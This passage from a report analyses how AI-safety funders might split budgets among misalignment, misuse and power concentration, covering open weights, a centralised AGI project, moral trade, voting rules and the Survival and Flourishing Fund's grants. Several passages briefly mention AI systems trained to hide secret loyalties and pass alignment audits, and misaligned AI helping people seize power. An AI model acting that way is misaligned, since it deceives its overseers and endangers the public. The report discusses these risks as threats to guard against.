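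The signatories mainly argue that open models limit the concentration of power. If many organisations can build on advanced models, the gains from AI are less likely to end up in a few hands, and customers don't have to depend on one supplier. They also argue that openness helps safety, because many researchers can search an open model for flaws, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

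The main danger is misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can bypass an open model's safeguards, for instance by training it further, and that the developer can't recall it. The signatories accept that developers can't control a model once it is released, but argue that defenders need capable models too.

Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement published by Anthropic, which didn't sign the letter, he gives the example of biology. Capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, but building a defence would take years even in the best case.

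Releasing a model openly could reduce or increase the risk from misalignment. Outside researchers can study an open model, but if it turns out to have dangerous goals, nobody can withdraw every copy.

The two sides also worry about different kinds of power concentration. The letter is about dominance by a few companies, which open weights could reduce. Amodei is most worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Releasing other models wouldn't prevent that, so he wants to keep advanced chips away from such governments. Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories build or sell services based on open models. Anthropic sells access to closed ones, though Amodei denies wanting protection from competition.

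There are options between a ban and unrestricted release. Amodei opposes a ban and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. These proposals allow a separate decision about each model, but publishing a model's weights is still irreversible.

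### One central AI project

Some proposals would merge the leading Western AI projects into one, closely tied to the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers how this would affect each risk.

Without Western rivals, the project would face less pressure to neglect safety. Pooling everyone's computing power might also increase the US lead over China, leaving more time to pause when AI becomes dangerous. But China might speed up in response, and stopping a project founded to beat China could be politically hard.

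The project would probably reduce misuse, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, so terrorists would find it harder to steal a model. But the project would also be a more tempting target and could provoke more serious attacks.

A central project would make power more concentrated. No other Western project would have the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the central project would have little commercial reason to share its best systems. Someone could also more easily plant a secret loyalty unnoticed. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect very unclear, but their best guess is that a central project would do more harm than good because of these dangers.

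Barnett and Scher rate a similar project against three alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. In their ratings, "lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
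|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries deter one another by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, moving from light regulation to a national project lowers the risk of misuse and raises the risk of lock-in, but leaves the risk of loss of control high. Someone who worries mostly about misalignment would have little reason to support the project. But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and two risks rated "high" could still differ considerably in size.

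The project's design could matter as much as whether it exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership with allies, which it acknowledges would reduce the number of leading projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". It therefore calls for oversight by Congress and the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralise, but recommends a board with legal authority to block the training of new models, protected channels for dissent, and plans for dealing with an internal power grab. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such safeguards would be enough, and ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

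### Opposed grants and moral trade

A funder with separate budgets could pay for both sides of this dispute. Suppose the misalignment manager spends $5 million promoting a central project while the power-concentration manager spends $5 million opposing it. If the two campaigns are equally effective, the funder has spent $10 million with no net effect.

Both managers would do better to fund something they both value, such as information security. In the earlier example, each valued a dollar spent on security at 0.7 of a dollar spent on their own risk. If they spend the whole $10 million on security, each gets 7 units of value instead of zero.

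In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes the same kind of deal between two colleagues. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, an aid charity they both support. Ord calls this moral trade, because it is possible only when people have different moral views. The same reasoning applies if the managers disagree about facts rather than values. Ord notes that people often trade shares because they disagree about what the shares will be worth.

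The two sides don't have to be evenly matched. If one manager planned to spend $8 million and the other $5 million, they could each cancel $5 million, leaving a $3 million campaign. A deal can also work if each manager thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two $5 million campaigns as equivalent to an unopposed $2.5 million campaign for their own side. They should still prefer giving the $10 million to security if a dollar for security is worth more to them than 25 cents for their own campaign.

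But neither manager wants to be the only one to stop campaigning. Suppose a side that runs an unopposed $5 million campaign gains 10 units and the other side loses 10. The table uses invented figures and lists the misalignment manager's result before the power-concentration manager's.

| | Power-concentration manager campaigns | Power-concentration manager funds security |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment manager campaigns | 0, 0 | 13.5, −6.5 |
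| Misalignment manager funds security | −6.5, 13.5 | 7, 7 |

Whatever the other manager does, each does better by campaigning, so both campaign and get nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A funder that employs both managers can forbid the two grants. If it has one set of probabilities and values, it can also work out whether a central project would be good overall, then support one side or neither. Two independent foundations have to make a deal and trust each other to keep it.

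### Why moral trades can fail

Each side first needs to know that the other is keeping its promise. Ord suggests checking receipts, repeating the deal every year so that a side that cheats would lose future cooperation, or having each side deposit money that it would lose by cheating. Grants are fairly easy to check because they usually leave a record.

It is harder to know what the other side would have done without a deal. If the power-concentration manager had already planned to drop the campaign and fund security, the misalignment manager has given up a campaign for nothing. No contract can settle this, and even the power-concentration manager may not know what they would have done. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when deals are short and the parties know each other well.

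A grant can also do harm by changing what other donors fund, especially when it goes to a compromise charity. The charity's other supporters may hold very different views, so freeing up their money could do harm, as Jeff Kaufman notes in *Counterfactual Trust*. If the $10 million fills a security group's budget, another donor who would have supported the group might pay to promote a central project instead. The power-concentration manager would then have indirectly helped fund that campaign.

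The possibility of a deal can also encourage threats. Ord imagines someone who doesn't care about animals and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, a foundation could announce a campaign it doesn't want so that its opponents will offer something in return for cancelling it. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse. But someone facing a single threat may still be better off giving in, even if that encourages more threats later.

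Deals can also hurt people who take no part in them. Suppose the power-concentration manager stops opposing a central project, and in return the misalignment manager stops opposing the release of open-weight models. Both might be satisfied, while the misuse manager faces a greater risk.

Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to organise such trades on a large scale by matching donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and sending the matched money to charities instead. The founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice on the rules, but the commissioners split 3–3, and the site closed before making any trades. Ord knew of nothing to prevent a similar site for causes outside elections, such as gun rights and gun control.

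### Settling a choice that can't be divided

Both sides of the central-project dispute could compromise by funding security, but the decision to publish a model's weights is all or nothing. Suppose the hypothetical funder controls a laboratory that has trained a powerful model and must decide whether to release its weights. The parliament has 50 delegates for misalignment, 30 for misuse and 20 for power concentration.

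The misalignment delegates slightly favour releasing the model because outside researchers could then study it. They value release as much as another $1 million for work on their own risk. The power-concentration delegates value release at $4 million, while the misuse delegates consider it as bad as losing $20 million. These figures are invented, and for simplicity each delegate values every extra million equally.

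Under majority voting by credence, the delegates vote 70 to 30 to release the weights, regardless of how much more the misuse delegates stand to lose.

**A lottery weighted by credence** would give the weights a 70% chance of release. As under proportional chances voting, this gives the minority some influence, but it works badly for irreversible decisions. If the laboratory produces four such models and holds a separate lottery for each, the chance of releasing at least one is over 99%.

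With vote trading, the misuse delegates can offer concessions on another decision, such as the budget. They might give $2 million of their $30 million to misalignment and $5 million to power concentration in return for votes against release. The budget becomes $52 million for misalignment, $23 million for misuse and $25 million for power concentration, and the laboratory keeps the weights private. All three groups prefer this to release. The misuse delegates lose $7 million but avoid a loss they consider equivalent to $20 million, and the other two groups each get $1 million more than release was worth to them.

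All three also prefer the deal to the lottery. Ord reaches a similar result with two people who each want help with their own project. Tossing a coin to choose one project could be better for both than working separately, but they did even better when the winner redirected some charitable donations to a cause the other preferred. Trading only helps if the minority has something to offer, so the misuse delegates lose if they have no money or votes that anyone wants.

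Suppose the delegates for any worldview can veto an option they consider severely harmful, meaning worse than losing $10 million. The misuse delegates would then block the release of the model's weights and pay nothing for it. This rule protects a minority from outcomes it considers catastrophic, and a laboratory that keeps the weights private can still publish them later.

Somebody has to decide how severe a harm must be, and how much credence a worldview needs, before that worldview can veto an option. Otherwise, a view with 1% of the credence could block almost anything. There may also be no option that everyone can accept. If a veto rules out every scenario with a "high" rating in Barnett and Scher's table, only the international halt remains. If the funder considers only the three AI risks and not war, mutual threats of sabotage remain as well. Both the national project and light regulation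 are ruled out either way, so the veto doesn't help a funder who has to choose between those two. Letting the current policy continue whenever the delegates disagree would favour light regulation, which Barnett and Scher consider extremely unsafe.

If the funder can compare the delegates' gains and losses on a common scale, it can decide by expected value instead of a vote. With the same invented numbers, releasing the weights has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−20) + 0.2 × 4 = −4.7, so the laboratory should keep them private.

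### How often the aims conflict

Davidson argues that reducing the risk of a human takeover doesn't typically increase the risk of an AI takeover. If one person or company could use AI to take over, rivals would have more reason to race. Someone attempting a takeover might also train AI systems to hide their loyalties and pass alignment audits, or rush them into military use without proper safeguards. A misaligned AI could also gain influence by helping ambitious people seize power. Preventing human power grabs would reduce these dangers. Many of the measures for doing so, such as audits and information security, also directly reduce both risks.

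Davidson makes an exception for centralisation. He guesses that one central project would reduce the risk from misalignment but increase the risk of a human takeover, so people worried about either risk should be wary of campaigning for their preferred side. In their joint paper, he and Hadshar are more doubtful about the first effect, and judge that centralising wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

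Some critics in the effective altruism community expect most work against power concentration to do more harm than good, because it would spread dangerous technologies that nobody can adequately defend against. That objection applies to releasing powerful models without effective safeguards, but much less to protecting whistleblowers, auditing models for secret loyalties or training AI to obey the law. Only a few of the possible measures that 80,000 Hours lists, such as sharing capabilities widely and building data centres in more democracies, would give more people access to powerful AI.

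Most measures on the list therefore fit Davidson's view, but their number is a poor guide to how much each would achieve. Funders can reduce power concentration without making misuse much easier if audits and legal protections can keep a powerful AI project in check, but the conflict between the two goals is much harder to avoid if only rivals with comparable AI can do so.

80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentrating power would make the other AI risks better or worse overall. A sole developer would have no competitors to race against, but the struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless. Work to prevent power concentration can also make that same risk worse, since stronger government oversight might stop a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so.

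Progress on alignment could also make an AI-assisted coup more likely. As 80,000 Hours points out, people may hesitate to use AI in a coup if they fear it will turn on them. Making AI systems more obedient would remove that deterrent unless developers trained them to refuse to help.

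## How funders have divided money for AI risk

No funder appears to publish a split of its money among misalignment, misuse and power concentration based on its credences in rival worldviews. The closest case is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Since 2024 it has had separate groups of evaluators for particular values, each with an estimated budget. In 2025 the final amounts differed greatly from those estimates.

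### The Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks

The fund sorts its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, into three tracks. The six people in the Main Track consider everything the fund cares about. The three in the Freedom Track are supposed to pay special attention to freedom, and the three in the Fairness Track to fairness.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* defines freedom and fairness. A society is free when people can pursue their own goals without fearing arbitrary interference from those in power. It is fair when people's chances in life don't avoidably depend on morally arbitrary facts, such as where they were born. The fund thinks everyone would benefit from both, but in today's politics the left tends to champion one and the right the other, so a group that looks for consensus may neglect them. The fund therefore wanted some reviewers who strongly believed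 in each.

Karnofsky's buckets were a response to doubt about which worldview was right, while the tracks address the risk that a committee will neglect a value even if none of its members rejects it.

Neither special track corresponds to one of the three AI risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track for 2026 is meant to find ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to protect free speech, privacy and self-government. The Fairness Track's aims include resisting monopolies over advanced AI and giving more of the world a say in how it is governed. Work on power concentration could fit either track, but neither is dedicated to misalignment or misuse.

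### How the S-Process works

The fund uses the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Applicants usually need a small advance grant before the recommenders will consider them. The recommenders then enter a marginal utility function for each application to show how valuable they think another dollar would be, given what the project has already received. They discuss the applications and adjust their functions as they learn more.

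Tallinn enters similar functions for the recommenders, which determine how much he defers to each one. *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement of a 2026 grantmaking platform that uses related software, explains the idea. A funder gives money to the evaluator with the best judgement until that person's next recommendation looks no better than the second-best evaluator's, then funds both, and so on down the list. The platform advises funders who don't know the evaluators to spend about 10 hours reading their work, compared with about 50 hours to choose projects directly. Deferring to evaluators also lets a funder divide money without assigning a credence to any worldview.

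*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes how the money was then handed out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was a Freedom recommender that year. The recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to whichever application they valued most, given the money it already had, until their budgets ran out. A project could do well with one enthusiastic supporter even if most recommenders were lukewarm.

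Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $3,000 to divide between an alignment laboratory and a group that supports whistleblowers. The table gives invented scores for each successive $1,000, and neither sees any value in giving a project more than $3,000.

| Recommender | Alignment laboratory: first, second, third $1,000 | Whistleblower group: first, second, third $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6 | 5, 3, 2 |
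| Ben | 9, 4, 1 | 7, 6, 5 |

Ana goes first and gives $1,000 to the laboratory. Ben would have done the same, since he scores its first $1,000 at 9. But Ana has already paid for that, and he scores its second $1,000 at only 4, so he gives to the whistleblower group instead. They continue this way until Ana has given $3,000 to the laboratory and Ben has given $3,000 to the whistleblower group. Ben gives the laboratory nothing, even though he thought its first $1,000 was the best use of money available, so records of who paid for a project don't always show who valued it.

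The fund also creates a synthetic recommender by averaging everyone's functions, giving each person equal influence. This helps projects that many people like moderately. In 2025 FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through the synthetic recommender.

### The 2025 results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the totals for each group of recommenders. The averages in the last column are calculated from those totals.

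| Recommenders | Estimate | Amount recommended | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic average | None | $3.58 million | Not applicable |
| Total | $10–20 million | $34.33 million | |

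About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too.

The large total is not very surprising, since most earlier rounds also exceeded their estimates, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2024, for instance, the fund expected to distribute $5 million to $15 million and distributed $19.86 million.

Using the midpoint of each estimate, the planned split was 60% for Main, 20% for Freedom and 20% for Fairness. The actual split, excluding the synthetic recommender, was 49%, 45% and 6%. The Freedom recommenders directed nearly eight times as much money as the Fairness recommenders, although the two tracks had the same number of people and the same estimate.

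Tallinn sets how much he defers to each person, so a track can grow because he trusts its members' judgement on many kinds of projects. Its growth therefore doesn't show that he came to value freedom eight times as much as fairness.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals by flag also support this reading. Applicants could flag their proposals for the fairness track, the freedom track or both. Proposals flagged for neither received $18.91 million, those flagged for both received $10.71 million, those for fairness alone $3.6 million and those for freedom alone $1.11 million.

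Proposals flagged for freedom therefore received $11.82 million in total from all recommenders. The Freedom recommenders gave out $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of their money went to proposals that weren't flagged for freedom. The true figure is probably higher, because other recommenders funded some of the flagged proposals. Flags are weak evidence of what a project is about, since an applicant loses little by ticking both boxes.

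The fund acknowledges that recommenders "crossed track boundaries substantially", which made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful. Some grants show how far they crossed.

| Organisation and relevant work | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute: misalignment | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA: screening DNA orders to prevent misuse | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
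| OAISIS: support for AI whistleblowers | $197,000 | $55,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Forethought: research that includes AI-enabled coups | $66,000 | $6,000 | $17,000 | $14,000 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received 34 times as much from Freedom recommenders as from Main ones. Forethought, which published much of the research on AI-enabled coups, received only $6,000 from Freedom recommenders. Neither amount is what one would expect if the Freedom Track were the fund's budget for power concentration.

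The fund clearly didn't reserve each track's money for a separate cause. But these figures don't prove that the Main recommenders thought little of the Institute's work, or that the Freedom recommenders thought little of Forethought's. Someone else may have paid first, and Forethought may also have asked for less money or had other donors.

### When people run the buckets

Recommenders had good reasons to look beyond their track. Mowshowitz asked at the first meeting how much to emphasise freedom, and was told to give it some emphasis but not to exclude everything else. He found few applications with a strong case based on freedom. He ranked those higher, but also funded what seemed to be the best causes even when they had no direct link to freedom.

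It was also hard to say what counted as promoting freedom. Mowshowitz points out that dead people can't be free, so someone who cares only about freedom still has a reason to prevent extinction. Light regulation now might protect freedom by preventing harsher policing later. Helping the United States stay ahead of China might also promote freedom, though he found that question complicated. Because freedom can be interpreted so broadly, a Freedom Track grant to a group working on misalignment may still fit the track's purpose.

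Recommenders differ from the imaginary delegates in the moral parliament, who care only about their own worldview. Mowshowitz says recommenders judge projects by Tallinn's charitable goals. Freedom recommenders are advisers with a particular emphasis, and a good adviser who finds few promising projects in one area will look elsewhere.

The same thing could happen to the hypothetical funder with $100 million. Suppose it hires one person to spend $50 million on misalignment, another to spend $30 million on misuse and a third to spend $20 million on power concentration. The third person finds only $5 million worth of good projects and gives the other $15 million to alignment research. The actual split is then 65/30/5 instead of the planned 50/30/20.

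Whether that is a failure depends on why the funder divided the money. If the three worldviews disagree only about facts, the funder should want money to move to where it does more good, provided the third person is right about the projects. If the funder wanted power concentration to have a fair share because its stakes can't be compared with those of the other risks, the third person has given most of that share away. The funder should have said whether unspent money could go to other risks or had to wait for better projects.

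A funder can reserve money for a cause by restricting which projects are eligible for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this in its three new rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each has its own recommenders, who consider only applications submitted to that round. In the main round, the tracks determine who the recommenders are, but every recommender can fund any eligible project.

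Strict boundaries also have drawbacks. A project that helps with several risks, such as one on information security, may not fit any round well. Dividing the evaluators makes it harder for them to share work. In 2024 the recommenders had well over 100 charities to assess, and Mowshowitz could compare notes with only the two other members of his track. He relied heavily on people he already trusted, and worried that this favoured insiders.

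Recommenders also try to predict what others will fund. Mowshowitz gave less weight to programmes that train new researchers, partly because he expected others to fund them. He also held back from large grants to well-known organisations that could raise money elsewhere. Taking other funders into account is sensible, but it makes it harder to infer anyone's priorities from their grants.

### The 2026 round

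The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. This includes $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track, $2 million to $4 million for each of the other two tracks, and $6 million to $12 million for three new rounds on other causes. The estimate for the Freedom Track is the same as in 2025, even though its recommenders directed $14 million that year.

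It planned to announce the main round's results in September 2026 and the others by the end of November. No results appear to be public as of early December, so it isn't yet clear whether the Freedom Track's large share in 2025 was a one-off.

Lightcone Commons has decided the grants in its first round. It relies on people even more, since several funders can each choose which evaluators to follow. Its announcement named Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures among the largest expected contributors. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Nobody sets an overall share for each worldview, so the division depends on which funders take part and whom they trust.

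### Funds organised by type of work

Other AI funders mostly organise their work by what grantees do. The Navigating Transformative AI fund at Coefficient Giving, by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, covers technical safety research, governance and policy, and building the field. Any of these kinds of work can help with more than one risk. A policy grant, for instance, might pay for work on biological weapons, whistleblower protection or safety tests for misaligned models.

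EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, takes a similar approach in its new Transformative AI Fund. The fund will focus mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance, along with supporting work such as field-building and forecasting. Its definition of governance includes how to run a society after artificial general intelligence arrives. EA Funds is also open to funding work on the welfare of digital minds and on making a good future better, but expects only a small minority of the fund's grants to go to these areas.

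The only limit it sets by type of risk is that it will support work on biological and nuclear threats only where they overlap with AI. This is because the team sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them. The team doesn't claim that these threats matter less.

This fund has about $1 million to start. It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million in total from 2017 onwards. EA Funds expects a lot of money from AI wealth to arrive soon and thinks too few organisations exist to use it well, so it wants to help new ones get started. Most grants will be below $150,000.

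The fund also wants to accept applications from anyone, partly to find projects that no funder had thought to ask for. Fixed shares for each risk would work against this, because the fund might have to reject an excellent misalignment project to save money for power-concentration projects that nobody has proposed. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause area. If it counted the three risks separately, other donors could see how the money was divided, even without shares set in advance.

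Organising by activity makes evaluation easier, because someone who understands machine learning can assess a new method for auditing models regardless of whether it would catch a misaligned goal or a loyalty planted by an insider. Funders also don't have to decide which risk's budget should cover a project that helps with several. But a funder can neglect one risk without noticing, since each programme's budget may look reasonable while none of them spends much on power concentration.

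AI companies classify AI risks in their own ways. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to technical safety and security sorts them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. An AI system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that needs repairs. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

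The paper covers misuse and misalignment but sets aside mistakes and structural risks. It says severe harm from mistakes is less likely and that ordinary safety practices can reduce it further. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create alone. The choice of risks is partly a judgement about which problems a technical team can solve, so it doesn't show how DeepMind would divide a philanthropic budget.

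Power concentration isn't one of the paper's four categories. A coup by someone using an AI system would presumably count as misuse, while a gradual shift of economic power to a few companies would look more like a structural risk. If so, the approach covers only the part of the problem that involves an individual wrongdoer.

### How much goes to each risk

Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate of spending on each of the three risks. Even one fund's grants are hard to classify. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round into one or two cause areas each, based on a brief look at their websites. It gives a minimum and a maximum for each area's funding. The minimum counts only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly in that area, and the maximum adds the full grants of any others that might belong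 there.

By this count, AI received about $29.4 million (range $28.2–30.6 million) and biosecurity about $2.6 million (range $2.3–2.9 million). The author would be very surprised if corrections changed any area's share by more than a few percentage points.

However, these figures don't correspond to misalignment and misuse. The minimum for biosecurity equals the combined grants to SecureBio and SecureDNA, and SecureDNA's screening also guards against misuse of AI. Some of the AI money also went to work on misuse. The count doesn't break down the $29.4 million by risk, and doing so would require a rule for projects that address several risks.

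William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, guesses that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to work on extreme human power concentration, after adjusting for quality. This is the best available comparison of the two.

That figure is very rough, as MacAskill offered it in an online discussion with a question mark and no calculation. The upper end is ten times the lower end, and the adjustment for quality is a matter of judgement. "AI safety" can include work on misuse as well as misalignment, and the guess leaves out most spending by governments and companies. MacAskill also works for an organisation that studies power concentration and thinks it deserves more attention. Still, the direction of the gap fits with how few people 80,000 Hours knows of who work on power concentration.

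Even a rough figure can help a funder decide where to give. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the AI safety work in MacAskill's guess is on misalignment, and use the invented weights of 50 for misalignment and 20 for power concentration. With logarithmic returns, misalignment should ideally get 2.5 times as much money as power concentration. If it actually gets 10 times as much, the next dollar does four times as much good in power concentration as in misalignment, and if it gets 100 times as much, the next dollar does 40 times as much good. A funder with these weights would favour power concentration anywhere in that range, as long as it could find projects worth funding.

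At the lower end of MacAskill's range, the next dollar should go to power concentration rather than misalignment unless the funder gives power concentration less than a tenth of the weight of misalignment. At the upper end, the threshold is a hundredth. There is no comparable estimate for misuse, so a donor who wants to fill the gaps in all three areas has to guess how large the gap for misuse is.

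## The objection that the split is arbitrary

A budget of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million is less exact than it looks, because it depends on which worldviews the funder includes and how much weight each one gets. Critics say that a funder could reasonably have made either choice differently, and that keeping the shares fixed wastes money. Coefficient Giving concedes part of this, describing its four worldviews as only some of the possible answers and expecting reasonable people to weigh them differently.

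### How many worldviews there are

Suppose the funder has no idea which risk matters most and divides the $100 million into three equal buckets, one of them for power concentration. The funder then notices that companies, governments and armies could each seize power in a different way, and that preventing each takes different work. Replacing the power concentration bucket with three makes five equal buckets. Power concentration's share rises from a third to 60%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The misuse manager could respond by separating biological weapons from cyberattacks, and every manager has a reason to keep subdividing.

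According to this objection, the split is arbitrary because the shares depend on the number of worldviews, and nothing settles where one worldview ends and the next begins. Open Philanthropy's 2018 list shows how easily the number can change. It came from two yes-or-no questions, whether to focus on the long term and whether to count animals. These give four combinations, but Karnofsky treated the two long-termist ones as a single worldview because they led to nearly the same grants. With equal shares, merging them would have cut long-termism's share from a half to a third. Karnofsky was planning to give long-termism at least half the money anyway, so the count didn't affect its share, but a funder who used equal shares would have had to justify the count.

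Lloyd describes investors who make the mistake of dividing their savings evenly among whatever funds their provider offers. Those offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while similar investors offered the reverse often put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd considers whether the appeal of splitting donations by credence is a similar bias. He replies that his intuition in favour of splitting holds up far better on reflection when the uncertainty is about morality than when it is about facts. This reply gives little support for splitting resources among AI risks, where most of the disagreement is about facts.

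Weighting by credence removes the counting problem. Suppose the funder divides a 20% credence in the power-concentration worldview into 8% for a corporate version, 7% for a state version and 5% for a military version. The three versions together still get $20 million. But the versions must not overlap. A government that takes over with its army's help fits both the state and military versions, and a funder who counts it under both will end up with a total credence above 20%.

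Acting only on the theory with the highest credence lacks this advantage because, as Plant also notes, splitting that theory into two versions can leave a rival with the highest credence.

Minimum shares make the split depend on how the risks are divided into buckets again. A funder might want every bucket to have at least $10 million, enough to pay for competent staff and the best projects. With three buckets of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, this minimum changes nothing. If power concentration is divided into three parts, the minimum raises each part to $10 million, so power concentration gets $30 million instead of $20 million and less is left for the other two risks. The table shows this invented budget in millions of dollars.

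| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal buckets | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Five equal buckets (power concentration in three parts) | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Six equal buckets (misuse also in two parts) | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| By credence, however many buckets | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| By credence, five buckets, at least $10 million each | 43.75 | 26.25 | 30 |

Bargaining can have the same effect. In the earlier example based on Kaczmarek and colleagues, each representative owned a share of the money, but all counted equally in dividing the benefits of a deal. When each valued security at 0.4 per dollar, the power-concentration representative gained 6.7 units from the deal and the other two gained 3.3 each. Under the same formula, replacing the power-concentration representative with three who want exactly the same thing gives the three a gain of 12 and leaves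 the others with 2 each.

A funder can avoid this by setting minimums for something easier to count than worldviews, such as teams of specialists. If one team can handle all three versions of power concentration, the three versions need only one minimum. Karnofsky's planned 10% for "straightforward charity" was also a minimum that didn't depend on counting worldviews.

### What a 30% credence means

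Credence can fix the counting problem only if the numbers mean something. A worldview's values and methods may not be true or false in the way a factual claim can be, so if a funder has 30% credence in the misuse worldview, it is unclear what the funder is 30% sure of.

Suppose the worldview has three parts: AI will soon help novices start a pandemic, deaths in the next decade matter as much as the loss of future generations, and funders should prefer well-documented dangers to speculative ones. In this invented example, the funder assigns them probabilities of 70%, 60% and 70%. If they are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. If someone adds a fourth independent part, that screening DNA orders works, with a probability of 80%, the total falls to about 24%, and the worldview gets less money because someone spelled it out in more detail.

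The split also depends on how the question is worded. If someone asks whether each risk is serious, the funder might answer 70% for misalignment, 60% for misuse and 50% for power concentration. These add up to 180%, because more than one risk can be serious. Scaling them to 100% gives shares of about 39%, 33% and 28%. If someone asks which risk will prove decisive, the same funder might answer 50%, 30% and 20%.

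Methods are the hardest part to quantify. Karnofsky objected that a single metric is unfair to people who distrust invented numbers, and the same objection applies equally to setting the size of a bucket by credence.

Open Philanthropy suggested treating credence in a worldview as the probability that the funder would endorse it after long reflection. This is a prediction about the funder's views on facts, values and methods. Karnofsky, for example, was instinctively sceptical that the possibility of a vast future population should dominate moral decisions. But he thought there was a chance of "easily over 10%" that he would eventually change his mind and value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would suggest.

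That prediction has a clear meaning, but it is too imprecise to base a budget on. "Over 10%" could mean 12% or 40%, and 40% would justify more than three times as much money as 12%.

The suggestion also leaves the process of reflection undefined. A funder who spent ten years talking to moral philosophers might reach a different conclusion from one who spent them talking to security officials. Nobody will ever complete the process, so nobody can check whether 30% was a good estimate. The funder might also finish still undecided, or with a worldview that wasn't on the list. If the chance of either is 25%, the three credences add up to only 75%, and the definition doesn't specify how to divide the remaining 25% of the resources.

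Reflection doesn't help much with factual questions unless it brings new evidence. Thinking for longer won't show whether AI can help a novice grow a virus. If the imagined reflection includes learning all the relevant facts, the chance that the funder would endorse a factual claim is the chance that it is true, and the funder may as well estimate that directly. Imagining reflection is more useful for questions of value.

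A defender can reply that rough weights do little harm. Suppose the funder spends 50% on misalignment, 30% on misuse and 20% on power concentration, but the right weights were 30, 50 and 20. If returns follow Karnofsky's curve, the funder does only about 3% less good than with the best division. Spending everything on misalignment would have done 59% less good than the best division.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, who supports worldview diversification, admits that choosing the shares is partly arbitrary and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that if a funder includes a worldview that deserved no money, that worldview gets only a small share, whereas in an expected-value calculation, a mistaken claim about enormous stakes could determine how the whole budget is spent.

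But the 3% figure assumes steeply diminishing returns and a common scale for measuring the loss. If the worldviews' values are incommensurable, nobody can say how much good is lost by using the wrong weights.

### Fixed shares in good and bad years

Even a funder with perfect weights could waste money by giving each area the same amount every year. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere, then at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argues that such fixed allocations lead to inconsistent choices.

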